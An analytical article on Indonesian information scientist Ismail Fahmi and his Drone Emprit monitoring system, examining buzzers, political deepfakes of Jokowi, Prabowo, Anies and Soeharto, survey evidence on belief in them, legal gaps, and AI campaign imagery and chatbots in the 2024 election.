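# Ismail Fahmi on AI-generated deepfakes and disinformation in Indonesia's 2024 election

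## Ismail Fahmi, Drone Emprit and the 2024 campaign

Ismail Fahmi is an Indonesian information scientist and the founder of Drone Emprit, a system that collects and analyses social media posts and online news articles. Indonesian news outlets quote his findings on who is pushing a hashtag or which politician people are talking about. Before the presidential election of 14 February 2024, he also spoke publicly about generative AI. Campaign teams were using it to create images of candidates and run chatbots, and deepfake videos were circulating of two living politicians and of Soeharto, who was president until 1998 and died in 2008.

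A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive. The two overlap only partly, because an openly labelled parody can be a deepfake without deceiving anyone, and a false rumour typed by hand is disinformation with no AI in it. According to Legowo's *Ketika Penyebaran Berita Palsu Melahirkan Industri Baru*, a 2023 case study of Drone Emprit, disinformation may aim to persuade readers to support a person as well as to oppose one, so a fake that flatters a candidate also counts.

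These concerns were common well before the vote. In July 2023 the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, invited Fahmi to speak at a webinar on AI and the coming election. ISEAS's announcement, *How Artificial Intelligence will influence Indonesia’s 2024 Elections*, warned that generative AI could produce messages aimed at people unhappy about the economy, inequality or ethnic and religious issues, and that the public had limited ability to tell fake from factual information. This is the organisers' wording, not Fahmi's.

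### The candidates and the shadow of 2019

Three pairs stood for president and vice-president. Antara's *Pakar imbau timses jaga ruang publik agar pemilih muda tidak golput*, a report from the state news agency, gives their ballot numbers:

1. Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta, with Muhaimin Iskandar
2. Prabowo Subianto, a retired general, with Gibran Rakabuming Raka
3. Ganjar Pranowo with Mahfud MD

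The official campaign ran from 28 November 2023 to 10 February 2024. Prabowo and Gibran won.

President Joko Widodo, whom Indonesians call Jokowi, was finishing his second term and could not stand for a third. His eldest son, Gibran, was Prabowo's running mate, even though Widodo had beaten Prabowo in both 2014 and 2019.

People feared that the 2024 election would repeat the 2019 one. Before the 2019 vote, Arab News carried a Reuters report based on interviews with more than a dozen members of online campaign teams, consultants and cyber experts, who described propaganda operations on behalf of both Widodo and Prabowo. The owner of one account said his team's election content reached at least a million people a week. By October 2022, the run-up to 2024 looked similar. The Jakarta Post's *As political discourse heats up on social media* (2022) cited a Drone Emprit analysis of the week after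 Anies left the governorship, in which anger was the most common emotion. Fahmi wrote that Anies's supporters and haters were trading insults, mostly over identity politics.

At a webinar in April 2024, summarised by ISEAS (2024), Fahmi said that the 2019 election had been marked by the degrading names each camp used for the other's supporters. In 2024, he said, such names did not catch on among younger people, who preferred to be entertained. Millennials and Generation Z made up 56% of voters, and Prabowo, with his "gemoy" (cute and cuddly) persona, dominated TikTok.

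### Fahmi's career and company

Fahmi earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the Institute of Technology Bandung, then a master's and a doctorate in information science at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. He teaches at the Islamic University of Indonesia in Yogyakarta. His speaker biography, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Ismail FAHMI*, lists research interests including natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), social network analysis and plagiarism detection. Drone Emprit more or less combines the first two.

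Fahmi built the prototype of Drone Emprit at night, over about a year, while working for a software company in the Netherlands. It was ready in 2010, according to *Penerapan Konsep Social Network Analysis*, Liendya's thesis on how Antara uses the system. The system's commercial name is Media Kernels, after his company PT Media Kernels Indonesia. "Drone Emprit" began as the nickname under which he published findings, and people now use the two names interchangeably.

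The company sells the system, marketing it to government, business, non-profit groups and educational institutions, and Legowo counted more than 70 clients. Fahmi and his university also set up Drone Emprit Academic, which gives students, researchers and journalists free access to social media data. Fahmi publishes through his personal Twitter account, which is in practice the public face of the system. It had 125,000 followers when Legowo checked, compared with 2,709 for the official Drone Emprit account.

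His findings can also shape news coverage before readers see them. Antara began experimenting with Drone Emprit in 2018. Liendya describes a daily editorial meeting where the team running the system presents trending topics and desk heads use them to refine their plans. A newsroom that works this way needs to notice when someone has pushed a topic artificially.

### How Drone Emprit turns posts into findings

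The procedure, as Liendya sets it out, is simple from the user's side:

1. The user chooses keywords for the question at hand.
2. The system gathers matching material. It collects from Twitter (now X) in real time, from other social media in batches, and from online news.
3. Software analyses what has come in. This includes sentiment, the share of posts about a person or subject that the software classes as positive, negative or neutral.
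4. The user picks an analysis from a dashboard: trends, influential accounts, a map of the network and so on.
5. If the keywords have caught too much irrelevant material, or missed too much that is relevant, the user changes them and starts again.

First results take under ten minutes, after which the system keeps collecting.

Databoks' *Anies becomes the most popular presidential candidate on Twitter* (2024) reported Fahmi's figures for the two-hour broadcast of the fifth presidential debate on 4 February 2024. Anies drew 160,426 mentions, about 45% of the total, while Prabowo drew 100,554 and Ganjar 95,276. Besides names, the keywords included "Abah Online" and "Park Ahn Nice" for Anies, "El Gemoy" for Prabowo, and some version of each candidate's ballot number. Drone Emprit's software classed sentiment about Anies as 86% positive, 6% negative and 8% neutral. Appreciative posts mentioned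 his use of sign language at the opening, while critical ones complained that the government was already carrying out some of his programmes.

Drone Emprit also uses social network analysis to make maps, which are harder to produce than counts and more distinctive. Each account is a point on the map, and a line joins two accounts when one reposts or mentions the other. Accounts that keep sharing one another's messages form clusters, and an analyst can then check which cluster a message started in and whether it spread to others.

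Fahmi's best-known use of this method came in September 2019, during student protests that had gathered under the hashtag #GejayanMemanggil. A second hashtag, #TurunkanJokowi ("bring Jokowi down"), began trending a day later, and people asked whether the students were behind it. Fahmi compared the patterns of the two hashtags and found that the accounts pushing #TurunkanJokowi lay outside the protest network, and that student accounts had neither written the hashtag nor amplified it. His thread drew more than 18,000 retweets, and news outlets including Tempo and Detik covered it. Legowo later traced the hashtag back to March 2018, well before the protests, which fits Fahmi's reading. The map could not show who had wanted the hashtag to trend.

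### What the method cannot show

The volume of online conversation does not measure electoral support. Anies led the debate-night count on X and also led on Instagram, but he lost the election. *Popularitas VS Realitas Elektoral* (Dewi and Pratiwi, 2025) cites a Drone Emprit figure of 45% of the Instagram conversation for Anies and Muhaimin. Dewi and Pratiwi attribute much of the gap between online popularity and votes to a "silent majority" who vote without posting about politics. Their explanation is plausible, but unlike the gap itself, it rests on interviews with three campaign influencers and one political expert.

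A count of posts is also a poor measure of how many people are involved, because one keen supporter can post a hundred times in an evening. The platform matters too. Fahmi told the April 2024 webinar that Anies's question-and-answer events had done well on X, but according to the ISEAS summary, X has among the fewest monthly active users of the platforms. A candidate can therefore come out ahead on X while most voters see almost nothing of the campaign.

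An analyst's findings also depend on what they choose to measure. In the last days of the campaign, Fahmi compared online attention to two stadium rallies, and Anies's came out ahead of Prabowo's. Databoks' *Drone Emprit Anies JIS campaign outperforms Prabowo GBK on Twitter* (2024) lists the sources as Twitter, Instagram, YouTube and online media. The list does not include TikTok, Prabowo's strongest platform, and the comparison left out Ganjar's rally in Semarang. The result may well be right for the sources Fahmi used, but a reader who saw only the headline would have learned little about the race.

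Sentiment analysis has its own weakness, which Fahmi has admitted. When he analysed reactions to *Dirty Vote*, a documentary about the conduct of the 2024 election, he found that the software could not distinguish negative posts attacking the film from those attacking the wrongdoing it described. These are opposite political positions, so he sensibly added human analysis. The problem is a reason to be a little wary of sentiment percentages that no human has checked, especially on subjects where people are angry at several things at once.

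Legowo notes that fact-checkers struggle to follow false stories into closed networks such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A system that reads public posts has the same limitation, so a deepfake shared in family chat groups could reach many people and barely appear in its data.

Drone Emprit cannot be used to determine whether people believed what they shared or whether it was true. Movanita (2024), in *Survey finds social media discussion, reporting on election fraud still trending*, reported Fahmi's finding that there was still a lot of talk about election fraud on 23 February, nine days after the vote. This is good evidence that people were talking about fraud, but on its own it is no evidence either way about whether fraud took place.

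### Clients who may also be subjects

Fahmi sells analysis to institutions, including government ones, and also publishes analysis of political fights in which such institutions take part, so it is an open question whether he can do both honestly.

*How one coder became Indonesia’s misinformation guru* (Werdmuller, 2021) quotes a 2021 profile from the news site Rest of World, which said the "overwhelming majority of observers" thought Fahmi managed to balance the interests of organisations that "could be either his clients or his targets". This is a finding about his reputation, and it carries some weight because rival camps had every reason to discredit him. However, observers cannot easily see which findings a company chooses not to publish.

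Drone Emprit's motto is "We don't claim to be neutral, but we insist on being truthful". Fahmi backs this up by being fairly open with his work. By June 2022 he had put 305 slide presentations online for anyone to download, so readers can check the published analyses for errors.

Fahmi's critics on Twitter often complained about something other than his accuracy. When #TurunkanJokowi trended again in April 2022, he concluded that people exploiting a student demonstration were probably behind it. One user replied that, to be fair, he should also examine who was promoting a third term for Jokowi or a delay to the election. That complaint was about his choice of topic, and a truthful analyst can still examine one side more than another. In December 2021, another user had sneered that anyone could buy his product. Fahmi responded with a video of a talk on the concept and technology behind Drone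 Emprit, which didn't really address the point about money.

Legowo found accusations against Fahmi but no hidden payment or slanted result, and her study covers only one Twitter account. She also describes partisans using his credibility without his involvement. For example, supporters of the politician Puan Maharani attached Puan's name to posts praising his data. It is probably fair to trust his published counts for what they measure, and to keep asking why he chose one comparison over another.

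### Buzzers before generative AI

"Buzzer" is the Indonesian term for someone paid to push political messages online, often through several accounts. Fahmi gave his fullest early account of buzzers at an online seminar on 30 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, which Rahmawati (2021) reported for Tempo in *Drone Emprit Founder Dissects Problems Surrounding 'Buzzers'*. He said buzzing had become a profession, and described buzzers as "cyber troops" who use bots (accounts that software runs), algorithms and other automation to manipulate opinion on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. He said governments, the military, political parties and major industries controlled these groups, which were organised into influencers, buzzers and teams of fans to amplify them. The groups could also troll opponents, run smear campaigns and deliberately polarise people.

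The claim that this is a profession is well supported. A campaign operator called Ibang told VICE in *'This Is Pure Business. It Has Nothing to Do With Personal Politics'* that he supervised a team of 20, with set tasks such as starting conversations or arguing in comment sections. Accounts could sell for the equivalent of hundreds of US dollars.

It is harder to say how much of the work was automated. In Rahmawati's report, Fahmi attributes the change mostly to automation. *Buzzer Works on Human-Machine Agency Role in Securing Indonesia's Voters Precinct* (Sianipar, Handayani and Patrissia, 2021) gives him some support. It draws on 328,474 tweets about the 2019 election and describes buzzers using bots to target undecided and swing voters. But Ibang's people carried on arguments manually. Most likely, humans wrote the material and software helped to spread it. If so, text-writing AI would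 later affect the writing itself, which bots had mostly not done.

His claim about who controls the troops is the most serious and the hardest to prove. He said that buzzers hide behind names and patterns. Later evidence gives some support to the military part of his claim. Amnesty International's *Indonesia* (2026) found dozens of accounts claiming to belong to the armed forces, alongside hundreds of anonymous ones, in campaigns that branded activists and journalists as foreign agents. But an account can falsely claim to be military. Lowy Institute's *Foreign interference and Indonesia's buzzer networks* reports the same difficulty with newer data from X, where the networks are visible but the people behind them remain hard to identify.

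In 2021, Fahmi proposed doing more research and telling the public which buzzers were targeting them and which stories were hoaxes. In *Political Buzzer Networks as Threat to Indonesian Democracy*, Halimatusa’diyah and Adam (2024) want the authorities to do more, including securing better compliance with the laws against fake and inflammatory content. Fahmi has been more cautious about the state's role. When asked at the April 2024 webinar how the government should regulate campaigning on social media, he said the rules should ensure fairness without infringing freedom of speech.

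## Deepfake videos of Soeharto, Prabowo and Jokowi

Five deepfakes come up repeatedly in reports on the 2024 campaign. One showed Jokowi speaking Mandarin, and two showed Prabowo and Anies speaking Arabic. In another, a party chairman scolded Anies over his poll numbers. In the fifth, Soeharto asked Indonesians to vote for Golkar, almost sixteen years after his death.

Fahmi does not seem to have commented publicly on any of these videos. Rayda's (2024) Channel News Asia report, *Indonesia Elections 2024*, describes all five but quotes him only on candidate images, chatbots and buzzers. At the July 2023 webinar, before any of the videos appeared, he said that AI could produce fake images and fake dialogues that would sway public opinion. Judging by the ISEAS summary, "dialogues" apparently meant chatbots replying to people's posts, so he was probably not predicting cloned voices. He also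 told Rayda that AI could mislead the public whether or not anyone intended it to, a point relevant to the Soeharto video.

### Jokowi in Mandarin

A video posted on YouTube in October 2023, lasting 1 minute 20 seconds, seemed to show Jokowi giving a speech in fluent Mandarin. The footage came from a real speech in October 2015, at a gala dinner in the United States whose hosts included the US-Indonesia Society (USINDO). Someone had replaced his voice and adjusted his face to fit. In an interview published by Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta (2023), the informatics lecturer Endang Wahyu Pamungkas said the software used data from Mandarin speakers and matched it to the president's facial expressions.

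The communications ministry, known as Kominfo, called the video misleading on 26 October. *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake* (Lahur, 2023) reported that the ministry had matched the footage to the original recording, which USINDO uploaded in November 2015. Lahur says that Jokowi gave the original speech in Indonesian, while Rayda and the university say he gave it in English.

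The YouTube video came down at once, but copies spread through messaging services. Rayda says they were especially popular among critics who wanted to portray Jokowi as pro-China. Private chats have no public view count, so the video's reach is unknown. The university's article says many people fell for it but gives no figure.

The video could lead viewers to believe that Jokowi speaks Mandarin, which would do him little harm, and to infer from his fluency that he is close to Beijing, which is the damaging claim. Kominfo could disprove the first belief by pointing to the original recording, but it had no similar way to address the second. Someone who already suspected Jokowi of favouring China could accept the correction and still suspect him.

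### Prabowo and Anies in Arabic

A month later, the same trick worked in favour of Prabowo, then defence minister, in a deepfake that showed him giving a speech in Arabic. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) traces the video to a speech he had given in Indonesian at the Defence Ministry that November. Kominfo listed the video as a hoax on 9 November. A similar clip of Anies appeared around the same time.

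Neither man speaks Arabic, according to Rayda, but the clips led many of their supporters to see them as accomplished linguists with strong Islamic credentials. That reputation is valuable in a country where most voters are Muslim. Rayda does not say who made or first posted either clip, and all three campaign teams denied using AI to spread disinformation.

The false claim in these videos is that Jokowi spoke Mandarin and Prabowo spoke Arabic. Most viewers presumably could not follow the Arabic, so they came away thinking that Prabowo spoke it well. A change of language can help or hurt a politician, depending on the audience. Mandarin was meant to make Jokowi look suspect, while Arabic made Prabowo look devout.

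Deepfakes that keep real footage and change only the voice are also harder to spot than wholly synthetic videos, journalism lecturer Lilik Mardjianto says in The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election*. A viewer who checks the setting, the clothes and the other people in the room will find nothing wrong.

### The fake scolding of Anies

The most straightforward attack was a video from late January 2024 with what sounded like a recording of Surya Paloh, chairman of the Nasdem party and an early backer of Anies, complaining that Anies was always bottom of the polls and that the party leaders had a headache. The fake Anies replied that he had tried his best and worked hard in the debates. Muhtadi and Wihardja think the aim was to portray Anies as Paloh's puppet.

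Experts told Rayda that the voices were similar but the phrasing and pronunciation were out of character. Anies responded quickly, telling a rally in Yogyakarta on 23 January that people had to be critical because AI could now generate sound and pictures that seemed real.

The conversation in this clip never happened, but the clip is hard to disprove. Kominfo could compare the Jokowi video with the original speech, but a supposedly private conversation has no public original, so the denial rests largely on the word of the two men and on experts' judgment of how the audio sounds.

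### Soeharto's appeal for Golkar

Erwin Aksa, Golkar's deputy chairman, posted the Soeharto video under his own name on Instagram and X over the weekend of 6–7 January 2024. Golkar had been Soeharto's political vehicle during his 32 years in power. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* cites an Indonesian news report that the party made the video.

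The three-minute video shows a lifelike Soeharto in a batik shirt. He introduces himself as Indonesia's second president and asks people to elect Golkar's candidates to the legislature. He then praises Jokowi and Jokowi's predecessor, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, for continuing his vision. Chen reports in *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* that the video had drawn more than 4.7 million views on X and had spread to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Golkar was the obvious beneficiary. Prabowo may have gained a little too, since Golkar backed him and he is Soeharto's former son-in-law.

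Erwin said the video was meant to remind people how important their votes were. Most of the critics BenarNews and Chen quote objected to using a dead man's face and voice for propaganda, although one called the video "clearly a lie". Anton Pratama, a 55-year-old retired officer, told Chen that he did not believe Soeharto was still alive, but feared that Soeharto and his ideology might be becoming popular again.

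Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Wihardja co-wrote, reports that 14.5% of survey respondents believed the speech was authentic, even though the video was probably meant as a campaign message rather than a deception. It is unclear what exactly they believed. Some may have taken it for an old recording, an easy mistake for anyone who missed the praise for Jokowi, who became president six years after Soeharto died.

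People who know the video is fake can also get a false impression of Soeharto's opinions. Golkar wrote the endorsement after his death, when he could not refuse to give it, and nobody knows what he would have thought of Jokowi or of the party in 2024.

Researchers often sort deepfakes by what their makers intended. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* finds no deceptive intent in half of the 78 uses of AI it examines from elections in 2024. Sorting by intent is a sensible way to decide whom to blame, but it is less useful for working out who was misled, as the 14.5% shows.

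### Who saw the deepfakes and who believed them

The best evidence on this comes from the survey that Muhtadi and Wihardja analysed. ISEAS and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia interviewed 2,020 eligible voters face to face in 34 provinces, randomly sampled starting from villages. The first round ran from 17 to 27 November 2023, just before the official campaign, and the second from 2 to 9 February 2024, near its end. 1,919 respondents took part in both rounds.

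In each round, interviewers asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each pair of candidates. In the second round, they also played the fake scolding and Prabowo's Arabic speech, and asked respondents whether they had seen each video before and whether the event had really happened. The table also includes the only figure Fulcrum gives for the Soeharto video.

| Deepfake | Had seen it before | Believed it | Doubted it | Did not know whether to believe it |
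|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Soeharto urging votes for Golkar | – | 14.5% | – | – |

Muhtadi and Wihardja describe exposure as low, which is fair in percentage terms, but 23.2% of Indonesia's about 204 million eligible voters would be some 47 million people. The scolding video had also been out for less than three weeks when the interviews ended.

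The flattering video was the most widely believed of the three. This might be because its footage was real, or because a politician speaking Arabic is less surprising than a dead man campaigning. The survey results cannot show which explanation is right.

At least three in ten of the respondents who believed the Prabowo video must have first seen it when an interviewer played it, because more people believed it than had seen it before. The 28.2% who believed it is therefore not the share of voters it misled during the campaign. Asking respondents whether the speech really happened also hinted that it might not have, a hint they wouldn't get from a relative who forwarded the clip. Fulcrum says that 60–75% of respondents "could identify" the deepfakes, which seems too generous. The possible answers for the Paloh and Prabowo videos were yes, doubtful and don't know, and doubting a video falls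 short of identifying it as fake.

#### Differences by candidate

Muhtadi and Wihardja then tested whether people believed what suited their candidate. They used logistic regression, a statistical method that here estimates how the odds of seeing or believing a video change as someone becomes more inclined to vote for a given pair. They controlled for gender, age, income, education and religion. Using the preferences that people gave in November, they found the following:

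- People more inclined to vote for Anies were less likely to believe the scolding. This result met the usual 95% standard of statistical significance.
- People more inclined towards Anies or Ganjar were less likely to believe that Prabowo had spoken Arabic, but only at the much weaker 85% level.
- People more inclined towards Prabowo were neither more nor less likely to believe the Arabic speech.
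- People more inclined towards Ganjar were less likely to have seen the Arabic speech, at the 95% level.

When Muhtadi and Wihardja used the February preferences instead, the pattern became stronger. Prabowo's supporters were now more likely to have seen both videos and more likely to believe the Arabic one, while supporters of Anies were less likely to believe either. But people gave those preferences in the same interview as their answers about the videos, so it is unclear whether liking Prabowo led people to believe the speech or the other way around.

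Using the November answers was meant to solve this problem, because a video cannot change a preference that someone stated before it came out. The scolding video appeared in January, so it could not have affected those answers. But Kominfo had listed the Arabic speech as a hoax eight days before the first interviews began, so that video could already have influenced some people's November answers. The result for the scolding video is therefore more trustworthy.

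Respondents with upper secondary or university education were less likely to believe either video than those who had not finished primary school. Internet users were more likely to have seen the videos but no more likely to believe them. The link between supporting Anies or Ganjar and doubting the Arabic speech was no longer statistically significant once Muhtadi and Wihardja accounted for whether people used TikTok for election information.

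The survey also covered claims unrelated to AI. For example, 48% had heard that nepotism influenced the Constitutional Court ruling that allowed Gibran's candidacy, and 31% believed it, more than believed any of the deepfakes. This was a political accusation and not necessarily false, so the comparison is loose. Still, supporters of different candidates disagreed more clearly about such claims than about the deepfakes. Muhtadi and Wihardja conclude that deepfakes "could be as polarising" as other disinformation, but their results suggest that those in 2024 were somewhat less polarising, which they attribute to the crude technology of the time. They did not measure whether any video changed a vote.

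### A law written for attacks

Indonesia's 2017 election law bars candidates from attacking their opponents, but this ban is hard to enforce against deepfakes. Khoirunnisa Nur Agustyati, who runs the election watchdog Perludem, told Rayda that officials must first prove that the people behind a deepfake have direct links to a campaign team. If they can't, prosecutors can turn to the penal code or the law on electronic information, which cover libel, slander and disinformation.

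The election law largely doesn't cover flattering deepfakes. Titi Anggraini, an election law expert at the University of Indonesia, told Rayda that it bars material that defames another candidate, provokes unrest or threatens violence. The Arabic speeches and the Soeharto video do none of this. She said they were still disinformation, and that the laws "are not yet equipped to deal with them".

Other laws do not fill the gap very well. Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta's article cites a provision of the electronic information law that carries up to six years in prison, but that provision concerns false information that causes consumers to lose money in electronic transactions. Voters misled into thinking that Prabowo speaks Arabic have not lost money. GovInsider's *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes* adds that the authorities can prosecute a hoax only if somebody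 reports an offence or a loss. Anies had good reason to report the fake scolding, but perhaps only a rival would report a video that makes a candidate look good.

According to BenarNews, the General Elections Commission's guidelines for online campaigning prohibited false information, which on a plain reading could include false praise. But the commission had no rules on AI, and a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, described its stance as hands-off. Perludem had proposed that campaigns label any content they made with AI. A label would have suited the Soeharto video well, since Golkar was not hiding its role, but it would have done little about clips that nobody admitted to making.

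The government's main response was an advisory circular that the communications ministry issued on 22 December 2023. It asked technology companies working on AI tools to be mindful of the harm their products could do, but it was not addressed to political parties. Erwin posted the Soeharto video about two weeks later.

Part of the gap has closed since the election. In December 2023, a few weeks before the Soeharto video appeared, the lawyer Gugum Ridho Putra argued at the Constitutional Court that candidates should not be free to present heavily manipulated images and voices as authentic. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), candidates must now use original, recent photographs of themselves, without excessive AI manipulation. The judges declined to add voices, or images combined with voices, to the campaign rules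 and left that to lawmakers. The ruling would probably not have covered any of the five deepfakes, because four of them depended on fake voices and Soeharto was not a candidate.

### Prabowo's warning as president

Deepfakes of Prabowo continued after he won. The Jakarta Post's *Victims swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025) describes videos in which he appears to hand out financial assistance. A single fake on one account drew 7.5 million views, more than the Soeharto video had on X. These videos also flatter Prabowo by making him look generous, but scammers used them to swindle viewers.

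At a cabinet meeting in 2026, Prabowo warned that AI could make people appear to say things they had never said, and said this often happened to him. ANTARA (2026) reports that he cited videos of himself singing beautifully, although he says he cannot sing, and giving speeches in Mandarin and Arabic, neither of which he speaks. He acknowledged that some of this content had at first seemed potentially advantageous. He did not say which, but the Arabic speech of November 2023 was probably one example.

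He was also worried about how such material spreads. He said one person with fairly cheap equipment can now run many accounts and make a small group's concerns look like those of a great many people. Fahmi had described buzzers in much the same way in 2021.

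## AI-made candidate images and campaign chatbots

Hardly anyone admitted to making the deepfakes, but two of the three campaigns openly used generative AI in their publicity. The Prabowo and Ganjar teams told Rayda that they wanted to offer supporters new experiences in a creative way.

### What each campaign made

Prabowo's team used AI to draw the 72-year-old retired general as a chubby, cheerful, childlike cartoon character, which it put on banners, posters and T-shirts. Prawira, Asy'ari and Alawi (2026), in *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024*, say the campaign adopted his nickname, "gemoy", from the public and internet users. The team also ran a site, PRABOWOGIBRAN.AI, that generated material for volunteers to post.

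Another of its tools, Fotober2.AI, made pictures of users posing with Prabowo and Gibran in settings such as a graduation or a mountain hike. Waty, Ihsan and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Digital Imaginary Contens in the 2024 Presidential Election* that users first had to give their gender, age range and province, and say whether they were thin or fat. Body shape presumably helped the software draw them. Waty and colleagues say the campaign also used the tool to profile voters by gender, age and region.

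Activists complained to the election supervisor that the team's television commercial for free school milk featured child actors, although the rules ban the use of children in campaigns. The team replied that the commercial was legal because AI had generated the children from text, according to The Jakarta Post's *Prabowo-Gibran team says AI characters used in campaign ad* (2023). That is a good answer if the ban exists to protect child actors, but using AI gets around the rule if its purpose is to keep children's faces out of politics.

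Ganjar's supporters used AI to make images of the 55-year-old former governor in trendy outfits, and his team used some of them as campaign material. Videos also showed a Ganjar–Mahfud hot air balloon at Jakarta's National Monument. Some viewers tried to check whether it was real, and the team explained that it had created the balloon with AI.

Both teams had chatbots that imitated their candidate. Prawira and colleagues say that Ganjar's bot copied his way of speaking by drawing on his speeches, media statements and biographies. Pangeran Siahaan, a campaign spokesperson, told Rayda that the bot could answer users' questions "the way Ganjar might answer them".

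Anies's team said he preferred not to use AI in his campaign because it was artificial. His spokesperson said he favoured real-life dialogue and wanted the public to see him for who he was. But his team, like the other two, admitted to Rayda that it used AI to map target voters, plan strategy and monitor the results. Waty and colleagues also list a WhatsApp chatbot for Anies, built with OpenAI's technology, but they take this from another publication, and it conflicts with what the team told Rayda directly. Supporters may have run the bot without the team.

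### Fahmi's argument against the cartoon

Fahmi doubted that any of this worked. His argument, as Rayda reported it on 4 February 2024, had four steps:

1. The cartoon did not reflect the real Prabowo.
2. People liked it at first.
3. That sentiment "plummeted" when the debates showed them Prabowo's true colours. Rayda explains that he had made fiery remarks and seemed infuriated when his rivals criticised him.
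4. AI cannot represent a person, or that person's ideas and complex character, and it is no substitute for human engagement. People therefore tire of it.

The cartoon was plainly unlike the man. Reuters' *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia holds largest election since boom* (2024) calls Prabowo a "once-feared former special forces commander", and allegations that he was involved in the disappearance of pro-democracy activists had dogged his earlier campaigns. But nobody would mistake a doe-eyed cartoon for a photograph. Prabowo also promoted the softer persona without AI by performing a "gemoy dance" himself, so it is difficult to say how much of the persona's success or failure was due to AI.

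There is also decent evidence that people liked the image. Reuters found it on billboards across the country, on sweatshirts and stickers, and prominently in TikTok posts tagged #Prabowo, which had about 19 billion views. Fika Juliana Putri, a 19-year-old shopkeeper in East Jakarta, told Reuters she would vote for Prabowo because he was cuddly. The story came out four days after the final debate, so the debates do not seem to have put her off.

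### Sentiment around the debates

Whether liking for the cartoon collapsed is a question that Fahmi's own system might help to answer. RSIS's *Indonesia’s Presidential Debates* (2024) gives Drone Emprit's figures for the share of positive sentiment after the first three debates:

| Debate | Prabowo's side | Anies's side | Ganjar's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2023, presidential | Prabowo 39% | Anies 64% | Ganjar 58% |
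| 22 December 2023, vice-presidential | Gibran 70% | Muhaimin 48% | Mahfud 69% |
| 7 January 2024, presidential | Prabowo 40% | Anies 76% | Ganjar 72% |

Prabowo did much worse than his rivals in both debates, but his sentiment figure rose slightly between them, from 39% to 40%. If sentiment plummeted, it did so by the end of the first debate, and these numbers cannot show that without a comparable figure from before 12 December. The last of the three presidential debates took place on the evening of the day Rayda's article appeared, so Fahmi had probably seen only the first two when he spoke.

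The figures also measure reactions to a debate rather than to a cartoon, and someone could dislike Prabowo's answers on defence and still enjoy the stickers. Gibran scored 70% ten days after Prabowo, his running mate, scored 39%, which suggests that sentiment depended heavily on who had just been on television.

Prabowo's debate performances also fared badly in some other counts. After the debate on 7 January, the monitoring firm Indonesia Indicator classed 47% of sentiment about him as negative, against 36% for Anies and 25% for Ganjar, according to Antara's *Indonesia Indicator sebut Anies menangkan hati warganet usai debat*. *Opini Publik terhadap Debat Capres 2024*, a study of live comments on the election commission's YouTube channel, found that negative comments were the largest group for Prabowo and Gibran in the first debate, at 34.5%.

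Other reports were more favourable to Prabowo. Antara's *Prabowo-Gibran pasangan yang paling dibicarakan di medsos* reports a count from the same month that put positive sentiment about Prabowo and Gibran at 70%, slightly above the figure for Anies and Muhaimin. Drone Emprit's 40% was for Prabowo alone, but the gap is still large enough to make either number weak evidence of public opinion. Jakarta Globe (2024) reported that Prabowo gained more than a million Instagram followers after the 7 January debate. Some may have followed him out of sympathy and others out of curiosity.

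Opinion polls barely changed. According to RSIS, Prabowo still led with around 45% after three debates, and the order of the candidates had not changed. Fahmi was right that Prabowo made a poor impression on people posting about the debates, but there is little evidence that they stopped liking the cartoon.

### The election result

Prabowo won in one round, which requires more than half the vote. RSIS had thought in January that this was unlikely. The General Elections Commission's official count gave him and Gibran 58.6%, Anies and Muhaimin 24.9%, and Ganjar and Mahfud 16.5%. Prawira and colleagues cite an Indikator exit poll in which 71% of Generation Z respondents, the cartoon's most obvious audience, had voted for Prabowo.

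Fahmi's account changed after the vote. According to ISEAS's summary of the April 2024 webinar, he said the "gemoy grandpa" had overtaken Ganjar on TikTok despite starting later. He credited the campaign's positioning, content strategy, habit of riding trends and unconventional methods. Even people too young to vote remembered the content. These comments are difficult to reconcile with his February statement that liking for the image itself had plummeted. The rest of his February view could still fit if the persona worked and the AI added little, and he did mention the dancing and singing in particular.

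Prabowo's victory doesn't prove that the cartoon won him votes. RSIS attributes his lead mostly to the popularity of Jokowi, whose son was on the ticket. A voter who wanted Jokowi's policies to continue could have found the cartoon silly and voted for Prabowo anyway. Fahmi argued at the webinar that the distribution of social assistance, another common explanation, had not influenced voters. Even if he is right, the cartoon is not the only remaining explanation.

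The TikTok figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Nineteen billion views would be more than 90 for each of Indonesia's 204 million eligible voters, so much of the total must be repeat viewing. A hashtag's total also includes views of opponents' posts, and many of the tagged posts may not have shown the cartoon.

The same caution applies to the sentiment figures, because people who post during a debate are not a representative sample of voters. Anies, their favourite, received only about a quarter of the vote. Measuring the cartoon's effect would have required asking the same voters about it before and after the debates, much as the panel survey on deepfakes interviewed people twice.

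### Whether people tired of AI

The most direct evidence comes from Prawira and colleagues, who collected 124 items of campaign material from X, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and interviewed social media users and supporters of all three candidate pairs. They give the number of interviewees as 18 in a table but 15 in the text. They found that reactions depended on the kind of AI. Ganjar's chatbot was received fairly positively, while the Prabowo campaign's AI images drew complaints that they were ugly, low in quality and disrespectful to artists.

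Some of the critics used the hashtag #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images"). They objected that AI image tools took artists' work without permission and that campaigns were putting the resulting images on posters and billboards. Defenders called the images innovation and suggested that artists worried about AI should stop uploading their work.

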